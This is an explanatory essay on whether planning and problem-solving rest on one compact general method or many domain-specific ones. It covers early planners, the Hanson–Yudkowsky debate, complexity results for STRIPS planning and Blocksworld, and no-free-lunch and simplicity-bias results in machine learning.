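# Is there one efficient method for planning and problem-solving in every domain, or only many special-case methods?

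## The question, the three answers and where they came from

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Examples include routing delivery vans, assembling a pump with a robot and finding a forced mate in chess. Researchers have written planning programs since the late 1950s, and have disagreed for nearly as long about whether one compact method could solve such problems efficiently in every field, or whether efficiency always comes from knowledge and techniques that work only in one field. Forecasts of how fast AI will advance are often based on one answer or the other.

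### A small delivery problem

A *planning problem* has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Suppose a van at a depot has to take one parcel from there to a clinic and another from a shop to the depot. Roads join all three places. The van can drive to another place, load a parcel that is where the van is, or unload a parcel it carries. A *state* is a full description of where everything is. The van is in one of three places and each parcel is either in one of those places or in the van, which makes 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 states. The shortest plans take seven actions. In one, the van loads the first parcel, drives to the clinic, unloads, drives to the shop, loads the second parcel, drives to the depot and unloads.

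A *domain* is a family of problems with the same kinds of objects, actions and rules. Parcel delivery, chess and protein design are all domains. The problem above is one of the smallest problems in the parcel delivery domain.

The obvious way to solve the van problem is *search*, which means trying out sequences of actions in a model of the problem. Search is easy here because the van never has more than four actions open to it, so there are at most 4⁷, or 16,384, seven-step sequences to try. But with *b* choices at each step, there are *b*ᵈ sequences of *d* steps, and that number grows quickly with *d*. Ten choices at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ sequences, which would take a computer checking a billion a second about 3,000 years. Faster hardware helps little, since a machine a thousand times faster gets only three steps deeper in the same time. A program can save work by remembering which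 states it has already reached, because many sequences end in the same state, but the number of states also grows quickly. With ten parcels and ten places, there are about 260 billion.

A *heuristic*, a quick estimate or rule for choosing which options to try first, can make search practical. For example, a delivery program might ignore any drive to a place where no parcel waits and none is due. If such rules leave two real choices at each of the 20 steps, about a million sequences remain, and the same computer can check them in a thousandth of a second. The number of sequences still grows exponentially, however, and at 60 steps, two choices per step would keep that computer busy for 36 years. A heuristic therefore increases the length of plan that search can handle, often by a lot, but doesn't remove the limit.

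A program can use knowledge about deliveries to avoid comparing alternative plans. If the van has plenty of room and fuel use doesn't matter, the program can take the parcels one at a time: drive to the parcel, load it, drive to its destination and unload it. This takes at most four actions per parcel, however many parcels there are. The route will be longer than necessary, but the plan works. This procedure is *domain-specific*, meaning that it uses knowledge that holds in one domain and not in others, so it is useless in chess. A *domain-independent* method starts from the formal description of a problem, with no built-in knowledge of either domain, and would have to discover for itself that it can deliver the parcels one at a time. The dispute is about whether any short method can make such discoveries efficiently across all the domains people care about.

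### From weak methods to the power of knowledge

The optimistic answer came first. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied both human thought and computer programs, described their General Problem Solver (GPS) in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), they called GPS perhaps the first program to separate general problem-solving mechanisms from the requirements of particular domains. They took many of its basic ideas from people who thought aloud while solving problems.

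GPS relied on means-ends analysis, a strategy that Sacerdoti, a planning researcher, explained in a 1979 survey of the field. The program finds the difference between the present state and the goal, then picks the action that would most reduce it. If that action is not yet possible, the program makes the action's preconditions its new goal and starts again. For the van, one difference is that the first parcel is not at the clinic. Unloading it there would fix that, but the parcel must first be in the van and the van must be at the clinic, so these become the next goals. The procedure is not specific to parcels, and Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw used an early GPS to find proofs in symbolic logic.

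Trouble starts when the program has two goals at once, because it usually has no good basis for choosing which to pursue first. If it sends the van to the clinic before loading the parcel, it has to bring the van back. In a large problem, the wrong order can lead to a long search for something impossible. Newell called such strategies "weak methods", and Sacerdoti judged them general and formally tractable but inadequate in practice for problems of any real complexity.

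Most of Sacerdoti's survey is a catalogue of remedies, which he called a diverse bag of tricks. A planner could sketch the important steps first and fill in the details later, or produce a nearly correct plan and repair its known types of bug. Many of these tricks apply in more than one domain, but they work by giving the program additional knowledge, such as which parts of a problem matter most. The most specialised remedy was to hand part of the job to a separate routine. When a robot has to reach a certain room, a route-finding algorithm working on a map of connected rooms does far better than general search. Siklossy and Dreussi, whom Sacerdoti cites, improved their system dramatically in this way. However, somebody has to write each routine and program the planner to recognise when to use it.

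Newell and Simon recognized that limited resources were the central problem. In the *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, they argued that a system with limited processing power, facing an exponentially expanding tree of possibilities, shows intelligence by "making wise choices of what to do next". This leaves open how the system comes to make wise choices.

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, hypothesized in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that a program's problem-solving power comes primarily from its specialist knowledge, and only very secondarily from the generality and power of its inference method. He wrote that programs had to be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". He thought the same was true of people, and in 1971 he and two colleagues had written that human problem-solvers are weak and shallow outside their specialty, and that a chess master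 is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. Since 1965 his group had been building DENDRAL, a program that did expert work in chemistry. He recalled that in 1967 people usually said it sounded like good chemistry but asked what it had to do with AI, and the 1977 hypothesis was his general answer.

His opening example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. His engineers extracted its 55 if-then rules from one specialist with the help of a hundred cases. On 150 new cases, its diagnoses agreed with the specialist's roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the engineers required. The specialist spent less than 50 hours on the project. To draw conclusions from the rules, the engineers used MYCIN, an older program for infectious diseases, with everything about infections removed.

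This is good evidence that a simple engine with the right rules can perform at an expert's level. It is weaker evidence that better engines would not help, because the PUFF work did not test a stronger engine with fewer rules. Diagnosis is also less demanding than planning, because it does not require a long chain of actions in which each one changes what is possible next. PUFF also complicates the debate, because its engine was general enough to move from diagnosing infections to diagnosing lung disease but contributed very little of the competence.

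### Content against architecture

The dispute returned in 2008 with higher stakes. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued for weeks in blog posts about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. They disagreed about speed largely because they disagreed about what intelligence consists of.

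Hanson used the word *content* for the things a mind knows, its routines and its strategies. In the definitions collected in Issawiki's *Architecture*, a system's content is its many small modular features, and its architecture is its most important and least modular ones. Hanson accepted that architectural insights exist, but thought they do not add up to enough for vast growth, which needs a big base of content.

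One of Hanson's first examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and he saw very clearly what those tools would look like. But the team never became radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have changed this. He thought most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

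Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, made the case more fully. Studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Veteran AI researchers tend to see new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. Recent successes, such as IBM's quiz program Watson, owed more to cheap hardware and the integration of many small contributions than to new designs. Hanson also cited Douglas Lenat, the creator of Eurisko, the AI system whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of content, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. He went on to build Cyc, an enormous store of knowledge. Hanson conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast.

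Hanson put the point in numbers in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He said intelligence could be simple if it has ten pieces, each of which must then be big, but not if it has 100,000. Tools in industry, education and biology seem to him to fit the second case, with most of the value in the more specific tools, so he expects the same of minds.

In *What I Think If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) held that intelligence is about being able to learn lots of things rather than knowing them, and he dismissed Cyc as a tape recording of sentences. He thought that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights. His model example of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a diagram of which variables influence which, together with rules for updating their probabilities as evidence comes in. The same mathematics works for diseases and engine faults, but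 a person or a learning procedure still has to supply the variables and numbers for each.

In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky had six reasons to expect powerful insights that nobody has found yet. Among them were that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, that human reasoning has many specific flaws a better design might avoid, and that humans have completely outstripped chimpanzees. He also pointed to the invention of science, a single practice that brought progress in many fields. Hanson replied to each reason. For example, he suggested that culture could explain the human lead over chimpanzees without any large change in the brain, and that science might have had to wait until enough people could communicate with one another.

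Both men were arguing mostly from analogy. The innovation studies bear on intelligence only if intelligence resembles locomotives and lawnmowers in the relevant way, and in 2019 Hanson himself called this the open question. Yudkowsky deliberately listed his positions without justifying them. The two argued again in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have since argued in public over whether human intelligence is general at all. Philosophers have not settled the matter either. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence is not a unified capacity, and that the term only means the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings.

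### Three views where there seemed to be two

The online essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, in circulation by 2022, states the alternatives most clearly. Its compact hypothesis is that some optimisation algorithms work efficiently across real-world domains without being assemblies of narrower algorithms. The definition requires efficiency because random search, which nobody would call intelligent, also eventually solves every problem with finitely many candidate answers. The algorithms need to work only in the domains that matter for real problems, not in every imaginable one. The rival ensemble hypothesis is that any algorithm that is not such an assembly is either very inefficient or not universal across those domains, and that a system copes with many domains by combining many narrow optimisers.

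A commenter under the essay objected that there should be three categories, not two. An agent might apply a single process to every task without adapting it ("simple"), generate special-purpose processes as needed ("universally adaptable"), or have a stock of special-purpose processes and little ability to go beyond them ("ensemble specialized"). The last two both reject the compact hypothesis but describe very different minds. The essay's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis had always mostly referred to the adaptable kind, and that a fixed stock was impractical because the world contains too many kinds of problem.

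With that division in place, the three answers to the planning question are as follows.

The *single-algorithm view* is that one compact, efficient method accounts for most problem-solving ability, so that improving it improves performance everywhere. For example, *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* claims that nearly all human minds contain "the algorithm for general intelligence", and that only the brain's limited computing power and the algorithm's limited access to the rest of the mind hold it back. On this view, a planner may still need facts about a domain, such as which roads exist, but it should not need a separate technique for each domain.

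The *patchwork view* is that efficient problem-solving is a large collection of special-case methods with no short general core. One argument for it is based on regularities, the patterns in a problem that let a solver skip work. Some are common to a great many problems; the rules for updating probabilities on evidence, for example, are useful almost everywhere. Others belong to a single problem, and solving a problem in reasonable time may require several of both kinds. If no algorithm can exploit every regularity in every problem in reasonable time, the best anyone can do is combine methods for many different regularities, which results in a long program that can't be compressed much. Matrix multiplication fits this picture, since the fastest methods for very large tables of numbers have grown more and more complicated. But the compact hypothesis is only about the problems the world presents,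 not all problems, so how strongly the argument counts against it depends largely on how many regularities those problems share.

The *general-learner view* is that the method for acquiring skills is general and compact, while the skills it produces are specific to their domains. *General intelligence*, an entry from the same circle of writers, defines its term in a way that comes close to this view. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, whereas humans have some central capacity for learning a huge variety of domains that evolution never programmed into them. The definition leaves open whether this learning produces a better all-purpose reasoner or one more specialised skill.

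Most of the confusion arises from that gap. A learning program a few hundred lines long might practise on delivery problems and produce a network of a billion numbers that plans routes superbly. It might then practise on chess and produce a second network that has little in common with the first. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view would see the few hundred lines as a general method, short and full of insight, while someone who shares Hanson's would see the two billion numbers as content, separate for each domain and far too messy to summarise. Both can treat the system as support for their view, even though they agree on every fact about it.

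For this reason, Issawiki recommends distinguishing the top-level algorithm from what it discovers. The algorithm can be very simple even if what it learns is full of messy detail. According to a remark collected there, Hanson's side would have to show both that minds need a lot of content and that there is no master trick for producing it. Hanson answered that a learner needs a good deal of content to begin with. Even a human baby inherits a lot about what to pay attention to, and then adults teach it. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much content has to be in place before learning can take over, and neither side has given a figure.

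*Transfer*, which is improvement in one domain as a result of training or progress in another, needs the same care. The commenter under *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* expected an adaptable agent to show a lot of transfer, because getting better at building special-purpose processes should help it in every field. The essay's author answered that a better learner mostly picks up the *next* domain faster and does not become more accurate in all the domains it already knows. They were describing different measurements. An experimenter can train a system on chess and then test its route planning, or can improve the learning program and then retrain it on both. Only a large gain in route planning in the first experiment favours the single-algorithm view over the general-learner view. Even then, what a player learns about particular arrangements of chess pieces will not transfer to other domains.

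Stated in their pure forms, the three views lead to different expectations about things that researchers can observe:

| | Single-algorithm view | Patchwork view | General-learner view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transfer** | Training in one domain helps in most others, including new ones | Little, except between domains that share a regularity | Skills mostly stay in their domain; a better learning method speeds up learning in all of them |
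| **Complexity of good systems** | A short problem-solving core, plus the facts of each domain | Long, with no short core, and longer with every domain added | A short learning program that produces large, messy skills |
| **Effect of removing domain data** | Small, as long as the system has the rules and the goal | Severe: the system falls back on slow search | The skill is missing until the system can get new data or practise |
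| **Sources of progress** | A few deep insights that improve everything at once | Thousands of small improvements, most of them useful in one domain | A few advances in learning methods, plus data, practice and computing power for each domain |

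## Theorems on how hard planning is in the worst case

Mathematicians can prove that, if a few widely believed conjectures are true, some kinds of problem, including planning, have no method that is both general and efficient. The proofs are about the *worst case*, the hardest problem of a given size, so how much they limit AI depends on how often the problems people care about are that hard.

### P, NP and PSPACE

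Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. A problem is in the class *P* if some method solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Sorting a list is in P. A problem is in *NP* if a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. For example, a dispatcher might ask whether any round trip through 50 addresses is shorter than 100 kilometres. Finding such a route may be hard, but checking a proposed one only requires adding up the distances. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in P and NP.

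A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. PSPACE-hard and PSPACE-complete are defined the same way, with PSPACE in place of NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, according to Communications of the ACM. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a statement such as "A or B or not C".

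Nobody has proved that NP, or even PSPACE, is larger than P. But most researchers assume that no polynomial-time method exists for any NP-complete problem, and none has been found. Claims in the rest of this discussion that a problem is hard rely on that assumption.

### Why planning is hard in general

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied STRIPS, a simple notation named after an early planning program. A state is a list of conditions, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. For instance, loading a parcel at the depot has two preconditions (the van is at the depot, and the parcel is at the depot) and two postconditions (the parcel is in the van, and it is no longer at the depot). Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

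To show that the problem is in PSPACE, he needed a method that uses little memory. With *n* conditions there are 2ⁿ states, and a plan never has to visit one twice, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. A program can try each state in turn as the plan's halfway point and check each half the same way. After *n* rounds of halving, the pieces are single actions, which the program can check directly. It only has to store one halfway state per round. But with even a hundred conditions, it could run for longer than the age of the universe.

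Bylander showed that planning is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE by rewriting a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as a planning problem. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Some of the planning conditions record which symbol is on each square, and others record where the machine is and what it is about to do. Each of the machine's rules becomes three actions for every square of tape, and the goal is for the machine to accept its input. A plan then exists exactly when the machine accepts. An efficient planner for all planning problems could therefore be used to predict the outcome of any computation that fits in a polynomial amount of memory.

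Some plans are also extremely long. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, moving 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number, so even writing the plan down takes time exponential in the number of discs.

Bylander then looked for restrictions that would make planning easy, and found that they must be severe. Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions, both requiring something to be true, and at most two postconditions. If actions can never make a condition false, it is still NP-complete. It can be solved in polynomial time if actions have no preconditions, or if each has only one and the number of goals is limited. It can also be solved in polynomial time if each action changes a single condition and its preconditions never require anything to be false. Of these easy cases, Bylander thought only planning without preconditions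 was well suited to means-ends analysis, the strategy behind GPS.

The results hold for every design of planner, and Bylander called them "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". Since the easy cases seemed to need quite different algorithms, he predicted that the study of general planning would turn into the study of many special-purpose problems, which is close to the patchwork view. But the form of the actions is a poor guide to how hard a domain is. Parcel delivery uses the kind of actions that make planning PSPACE-complete, yet a program can solve it without search by delivering the parcels one at a time. The theorem covers every problem that such actions can express, including encodings of Turing machines, and delivery problems are a tiny part of that set.

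PSPACE-completeness also does not settle how fast the number of steps grows. A method that took 2 to the power √*n* steps on a problem with *n* conditions would not be polynomial, but it would solve a problem with 900 conditions in about a billion steps. The *exponential time hypothesis*, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, would rule out such methods for satisfiability. Under this hypothesis, every method needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps on some problems with *n* variables and three variables per clause, where *c* is a fixed number greater than zero.

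Bäckström and Jonsson (2016), in *Upper and Lower Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, extended this to planning. They rewrote satisfiability problems as planning problems of about the same size, with actions that set each variable to true or false and actions that mark each clause as satisfied. A planner that took less than exponential time would therefore solve satisfiability faster than the hypothesis allows. They considered every restriction on the number and kind of preconditions and effects, and found that each resulting class was either polynomial or fully exponential. They also noted that heuristic search, though often preferable in practice, has no advantage in the worst case. However, *c* could be small. If it were 0.01, the number of steps would reach a billion only at about 3,000 variables.

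### Blocksworld

Planning researchers have used the toy domain Blocksworld more than any other. Cubical blocks stand in stacks on a table that has room for all of them. The only action is to move a block with nothing on top of it to the table or onto another clear block, and the task is to turn one arrangement into another. Ten blocks have about 59 million possible arrangements and twenty have more than 10²⁰, so searching through them all soon becomes hopeless.

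Yet finding a plan is trivial. The program puts every block on the table and then builds the goal stacks from the bottom up. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) points out that this takes at most two moves per block, and that the time to produce the plan grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. The program avoids an exponential search because it knows that the table never fills up, so a block there is never in the way.

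Gupta and Nau proved, however, that finding the *shortest* plan is NP-hard. They traced the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose block A is on B and block C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Neither A nor C can go straight to its final place, because the other is in the way. Putting one of them on the table first solves the problem in three moves, whereas putting both there takes four. Either block will do here, but when many deadlocks overlap in a large problem, moving one well-chosen block can break several at once, and the program has to find the smallest set of blocks that breaks them all. Gupta and Nau showed that this is at least as hard as finding the fewest arrows to delete from a network so that no loops remain, a known NP-complete problem. When a problem has no deadlocks, a simple program that moves blocks straight to their final positions whenever it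 can will find a shortest plan in polynomial time.

In the blocks world, settling for less than the shortest plan adds little to the plan's length. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux (1996) planned for ten thousand blocks in a second, and their plans were on average well under twice the shortest possible length. They conjectured that for very large problems the simplest fast method could be as good on average as an optimal one. Their program for finding the shortest plans handles only up to about 150 blocks, according to their web page *Blocks World*.

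The same gap appears in other domains. *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation and Manipulation Domains* (Helmert, 2001) analyses the eleven domains from the planning competitions of 1998 and 2000. In six of them a program can find some plan in polynomial time, but in three of those six, including Blocksworld and a delivery domain called Logistics, finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. In four others, among them the card game FreeCell, finding any plan is already NP-hard, and in the last one plans can be exponentially long. Helmert also found that delivery becomes hard as soon as fuel is limited, since a limit on fuel works much like a limit on the length of the plan. A shortcut such as delivering parcels one at a time can therefore stop working after a small change to the rules, because the van may run out of fuel halfway.

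The Blocksworld shortcut, however, is not limited to blocks. Bylander noted that a slightly modified Blocksworld belongs to one of his polynomial classes, and that the algorithm for the whole class searches for a suitable intermediate state between the start and the goal. In Blocksworld, that state has every block on the table. A domain-independent planner could detect that a problem has the right form and apply the algorithm without knowing anything about blocks, but this would not help in domains of a different form.

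### The argument that complexity limits AI

Some writers have argued that the hardness of such problems will keep AI from becoming vastly more capable than people. Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, wrote that most real-world problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. He noted that protein folding, drug simulation and the design of new materials were still hard, even though computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s. Modeling molecules exactly requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is infeasible for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximations, which are also the least accurate, take four times as long when the system doubles in size. Naam suggested that designing intelligence might be similar, in which case an AI's improvements to itself would taper off.

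Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI* (2018), Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, inferred that people who work on such problems need not worry about their jobs, at least for now. He also took the patchwork view, writing that human intelligence is "not just one trick or technique" but many.

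Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the premises that arguments of this kind need:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are in hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve tasks in those classes only when the problems are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
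5. Slightly larger rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

If all five premises are true, even the best AI will have only small effects. If we also assume that many small effects add up to a small total, the same holds for all AIs together. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows, but considers each of the premises questionable or false.

### Ways around the worst case

Most of Branwen's replies are to the first premise. Proofs of NP-hardness typically concern methods that give an exact, optimal answer in every case, and people seldom need such a method. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard. With 85,900 cities, the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, yet researchers have solved a problem of that size. For another problem, with 1,904,711 cities, they had by 2007 found a tour within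 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. Closing the remaining gap can take an enormous amount of computing, but most delivery companies don't need to close it.

Typical problems can also be far easier than the worst ones. Engineers routinely use satisfiability programs in computer security and theorem proving, and a planner can use them too by first translating its problem into clauses. Branwen cites a planner that Jussi Rintanen described in 2012. On a test problem about scheduling satellites, the translation had almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, but the planner found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a choice. Bylander, too, had found that a planner can solve most problems efficiently under certain assumptions about which problems turn up, though real problems may not fit those assumptions.

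Specialisation is another way to avoid a worst-case limit. A program that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs about *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case. If the items are whole numbers from a limited range, a program can instead count how often each one occurs, which takes time proportional to *n*. People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may see less well than a human worker, but the owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow.

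Protein folding has since become an example against Naam, because biologists turned out not to need an exact simulation to predict most protein shapes. In 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins with an accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements, without solving the Schrödinger equation. DeepMind had trained it on known structures and on the sequences of related proteins, so it could exploit regularities in the proteins that evolution has produced. Those proteins fold quickly inside cells, which suggests that they are not the worst cases. Exact simulation is as hard as ever, and AlphaFold 2 does not simulate what a drug does in the body, another of Naam's examples.

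The third premise ignores constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality, which complexity classes leave out. Two solvers can face the same growth in difficulty and still perform very differently. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that if P and NP differ, the limit might apply to human brains as much as to computers. To defeat humanity, robots would not have to solve every problem in NP efficiently. They would "merely need to be smarter than us", with heuristics that are imperfect but better than ours. In Go, for example, deciding who wins from a given position is at least PSPACE-hard as boards get larger, but programs beat the best human players, who face the same difficulty. Myhrvold listed chess and Go among AI's most impressive achievements, and Branwen thinks that this refutes his argument.

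How much a constant-factor speedup helps depends on how fast the work grows. A machine a thousand times faster can handle problems about 32 times larger if the work grows with the square of the problem's size, but it can plan only a few steps further if the work grows exponentially, as it does with the length of a plan. Branwen's reply is therefore strong against Naam's point about approximate chemistry but much weaker against an exponential search.

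Branwen disputes the last two premises, arguing that small advantages can decide contests and accumulate over time. By the standard rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94 per cent in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This argument is about how much AI matters and would hold under any of the three views of how problem-solving works.

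In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues offered a complexity-theoretic proof that no efficient procedure can learn humanlike behaviour from examples. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the same proof would apply to classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would even apply to telling dark images from light ones. The proof requires the procedure to learn from any data that a program could efficiently generate, including data as scrambled as the output of a cipher, but human behaviour has much more structure than that. Chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy's argument shows only that the proof fails, leaving open whether a machine can learn humanlike behaviour efficiently.

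### Whether the problems that matter share structure

Unless the standard conjectures fail, no method, however intelligent, can solve every planning problem efficiently. This refutes the view that a single algorithm could handle all possible problems, but few people hold that view. The compact hypothesis, for example, covers only the domains that matter in the real world. The theorems also don't show that any particular problem is out of reach. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online essay, points out that they describe fully general methods as problems grow without limit, while a solver facing one particular problem may find a regularity to exploit, accept an approximation or avoid having to solve it.

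A commenter on that essay suggested that combinatorial explosion could still be a soft limit on intelligence, because even a clever solver must eventually find the best answer by trial and error. The essay's author replied that people design engines and computer chips without trying astronomically many designs, though evolution failed to produce either in billions of years. The author expects some ciphers to withstand even a superintelligence. But cryptographers deliberately remove every pattern that would let an attacker skip the search, while delivery-route problems are not designed to resist shortcuts.

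Several ways around the worst case give up generality, which fits the patchwork view. Counting works for sorting numbers from a limited range, AlphaFold 2 works for proteins, and moving every block to the table works when the table has room. Approximation gives up optimality instead, and can remain quite general. Satisfiability programs are also evidence against a pure patchwork, since one program can work on problems from security, theorem proving and planning.

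A heuristic from planning research provides more direct evidence of shared structure. *Where “Ignoring Delete Lists” Works* (Hoffmann, 2005) reports that domain-independent planners made vast progress between 1998 and 2004, mainly thanks to heuristics that pretend actions never make anything false. In the van problem, the van would still count as being at the depot after driving away. The simplified problem takes six actions and the real one takes seven, so six is a good estimate of the distance to the goal. A program can find some plan for the simplified problem in polynomial time, as long as no precondition requires something to be false. This one short idea helped in many of the common test domains, which would be unlikely if their difficulties had nothing in common. But researchers chose those domains, and complexity theory can't show how closely problems elsewhere resemble them.

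## Theorems about universal learners and universal search

A solver that lacks the right shortcut for a domain may be able to learn it from examples, as AlphaFold 2 learned regularities in proteins. If one short learning program could do this efficiently in every domain, the patchwork view would be wrong. Some theorems about learning and search seem to rule out a universal method, while others provide one that is far too slow to use.

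### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a learner has to answer a yes/no question about three items, A, B and C. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of correct answers. The learner sees that the answer for A is yes and the answer for B is no. Only two of the eight sets fit, and they differ on C, so whatever the learner guesses about C is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same is true for the other three combinations of answers to A and B. Over all eight sets, every learner therefore averages exactly 50 per cent on C, whether it looks for patterns, tosses a coin or bets against every pattern it finds.

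In the 1990s, Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert proved this for yes/no problems of any size. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version for any number of possible answers by counting functions. A function here assigns an answer to every question. With *n* questions, *k* possible answers to each and *m* answers already seen, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. Each possible answer to a new question occurs in an equal share of them.

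In their example, the questions and answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that the answer to 4 is 4, to 8 is 8 and to 11 is 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three examples, and each of the 19 possible answers to 0 comes from about 15 quintillion of them. Most people would guess that the answer to 0 is 0. But one function that fits is *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), where the count starts again at 0 after 18, and it gives 9 as the answer to 0.

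If every series of problems is equally likely, solving a thousand problems doesn't help a learner with the next one either. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by treating each whole problem as a single observation and repeating the count. A learner can therefore do better than chance only if it starts with a preference among functions that suits the problems it meets.

### Why one learner can still do well in many domains

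People often cite the no free lunch theorem to argue that each problem needs a specially tailored learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, replied that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and that almost none of these resemble real ones.

They made this precise with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it. Most possible data are like the coin tosses, because at most one string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. So if all functions are equally likely, a learner will nearly always face noise.

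To test whether real data are different, Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on standard datasets and used them to compress the correct answers. When a network gives the right answer a high probability, a code based on its predictions can record that answer in a fraction of a bit. The researchers also counted the bits needed to store the network and the decoding program, so memorising the answers would give no advantage. For most of the tables they tried, and for two collections of small photographs, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the answers, which would almost never happen with random answers.

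They then trained networks designed for photographs on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts. Each column became one pixel of an artificial picture. The networks were designed for pictures in which neighbouring pixels are related, but in these pictures neighbouring pixels had no special relation. The networks still predicted well on new rows, and nearly all of this success followed from how far the researchers could compress the trained networks.

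Another test used number sequences that come from short formulas. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i*, where *i* is the position in the sequence, starting from 0, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to a sequence as the shortest formula for it got longer. This bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. GPT-3 might have acquired the bias from its training text, so the researchers also tested untrained copies of an older model, GPT-2, with random parameters. These also produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

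The results are good evidence that many domains share structure that a single kind of learner can use. But every task was a prediction, and predicting a delay is much easier than finding a long sequence of actions that avoids it. Goldblum and colleagues point out a limit that matters for planning. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, spends a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it can't carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well.

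Even if different domains need different learners, a program can choose between them. Goldblum and colleagues considered a program that tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picks the best. They calculated that, with more than 99 per cent probability, the chosen model's error rate on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so a short rule can select from a huge collection of specialised models. But someone still has to supply the models, and running them all takes a lot of computing.

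### Simple in which language?

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Goldblum's co-author Andrew Gordon Wilson used these findings to recommend that general-purpose learners allow a very wide range of hypotheses but prefer those with short descriptions. A mathematical bound supports this approach by showing that if a hypothesis has a short description and fits enough training data well, it will probably do nearly as well on new data of the same kind.

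*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that the length of a description depends on the language. In ordinary notation, "the answer equals the question" is shorter than the rival formula that gives 9, but the rival is shorter in a language that has a one-letter name for it. Wilson's bound holds for any language that the learner fixes in advance, so it gives no reason to prefer one. It also doesn't guarantee that any short description fits the data.

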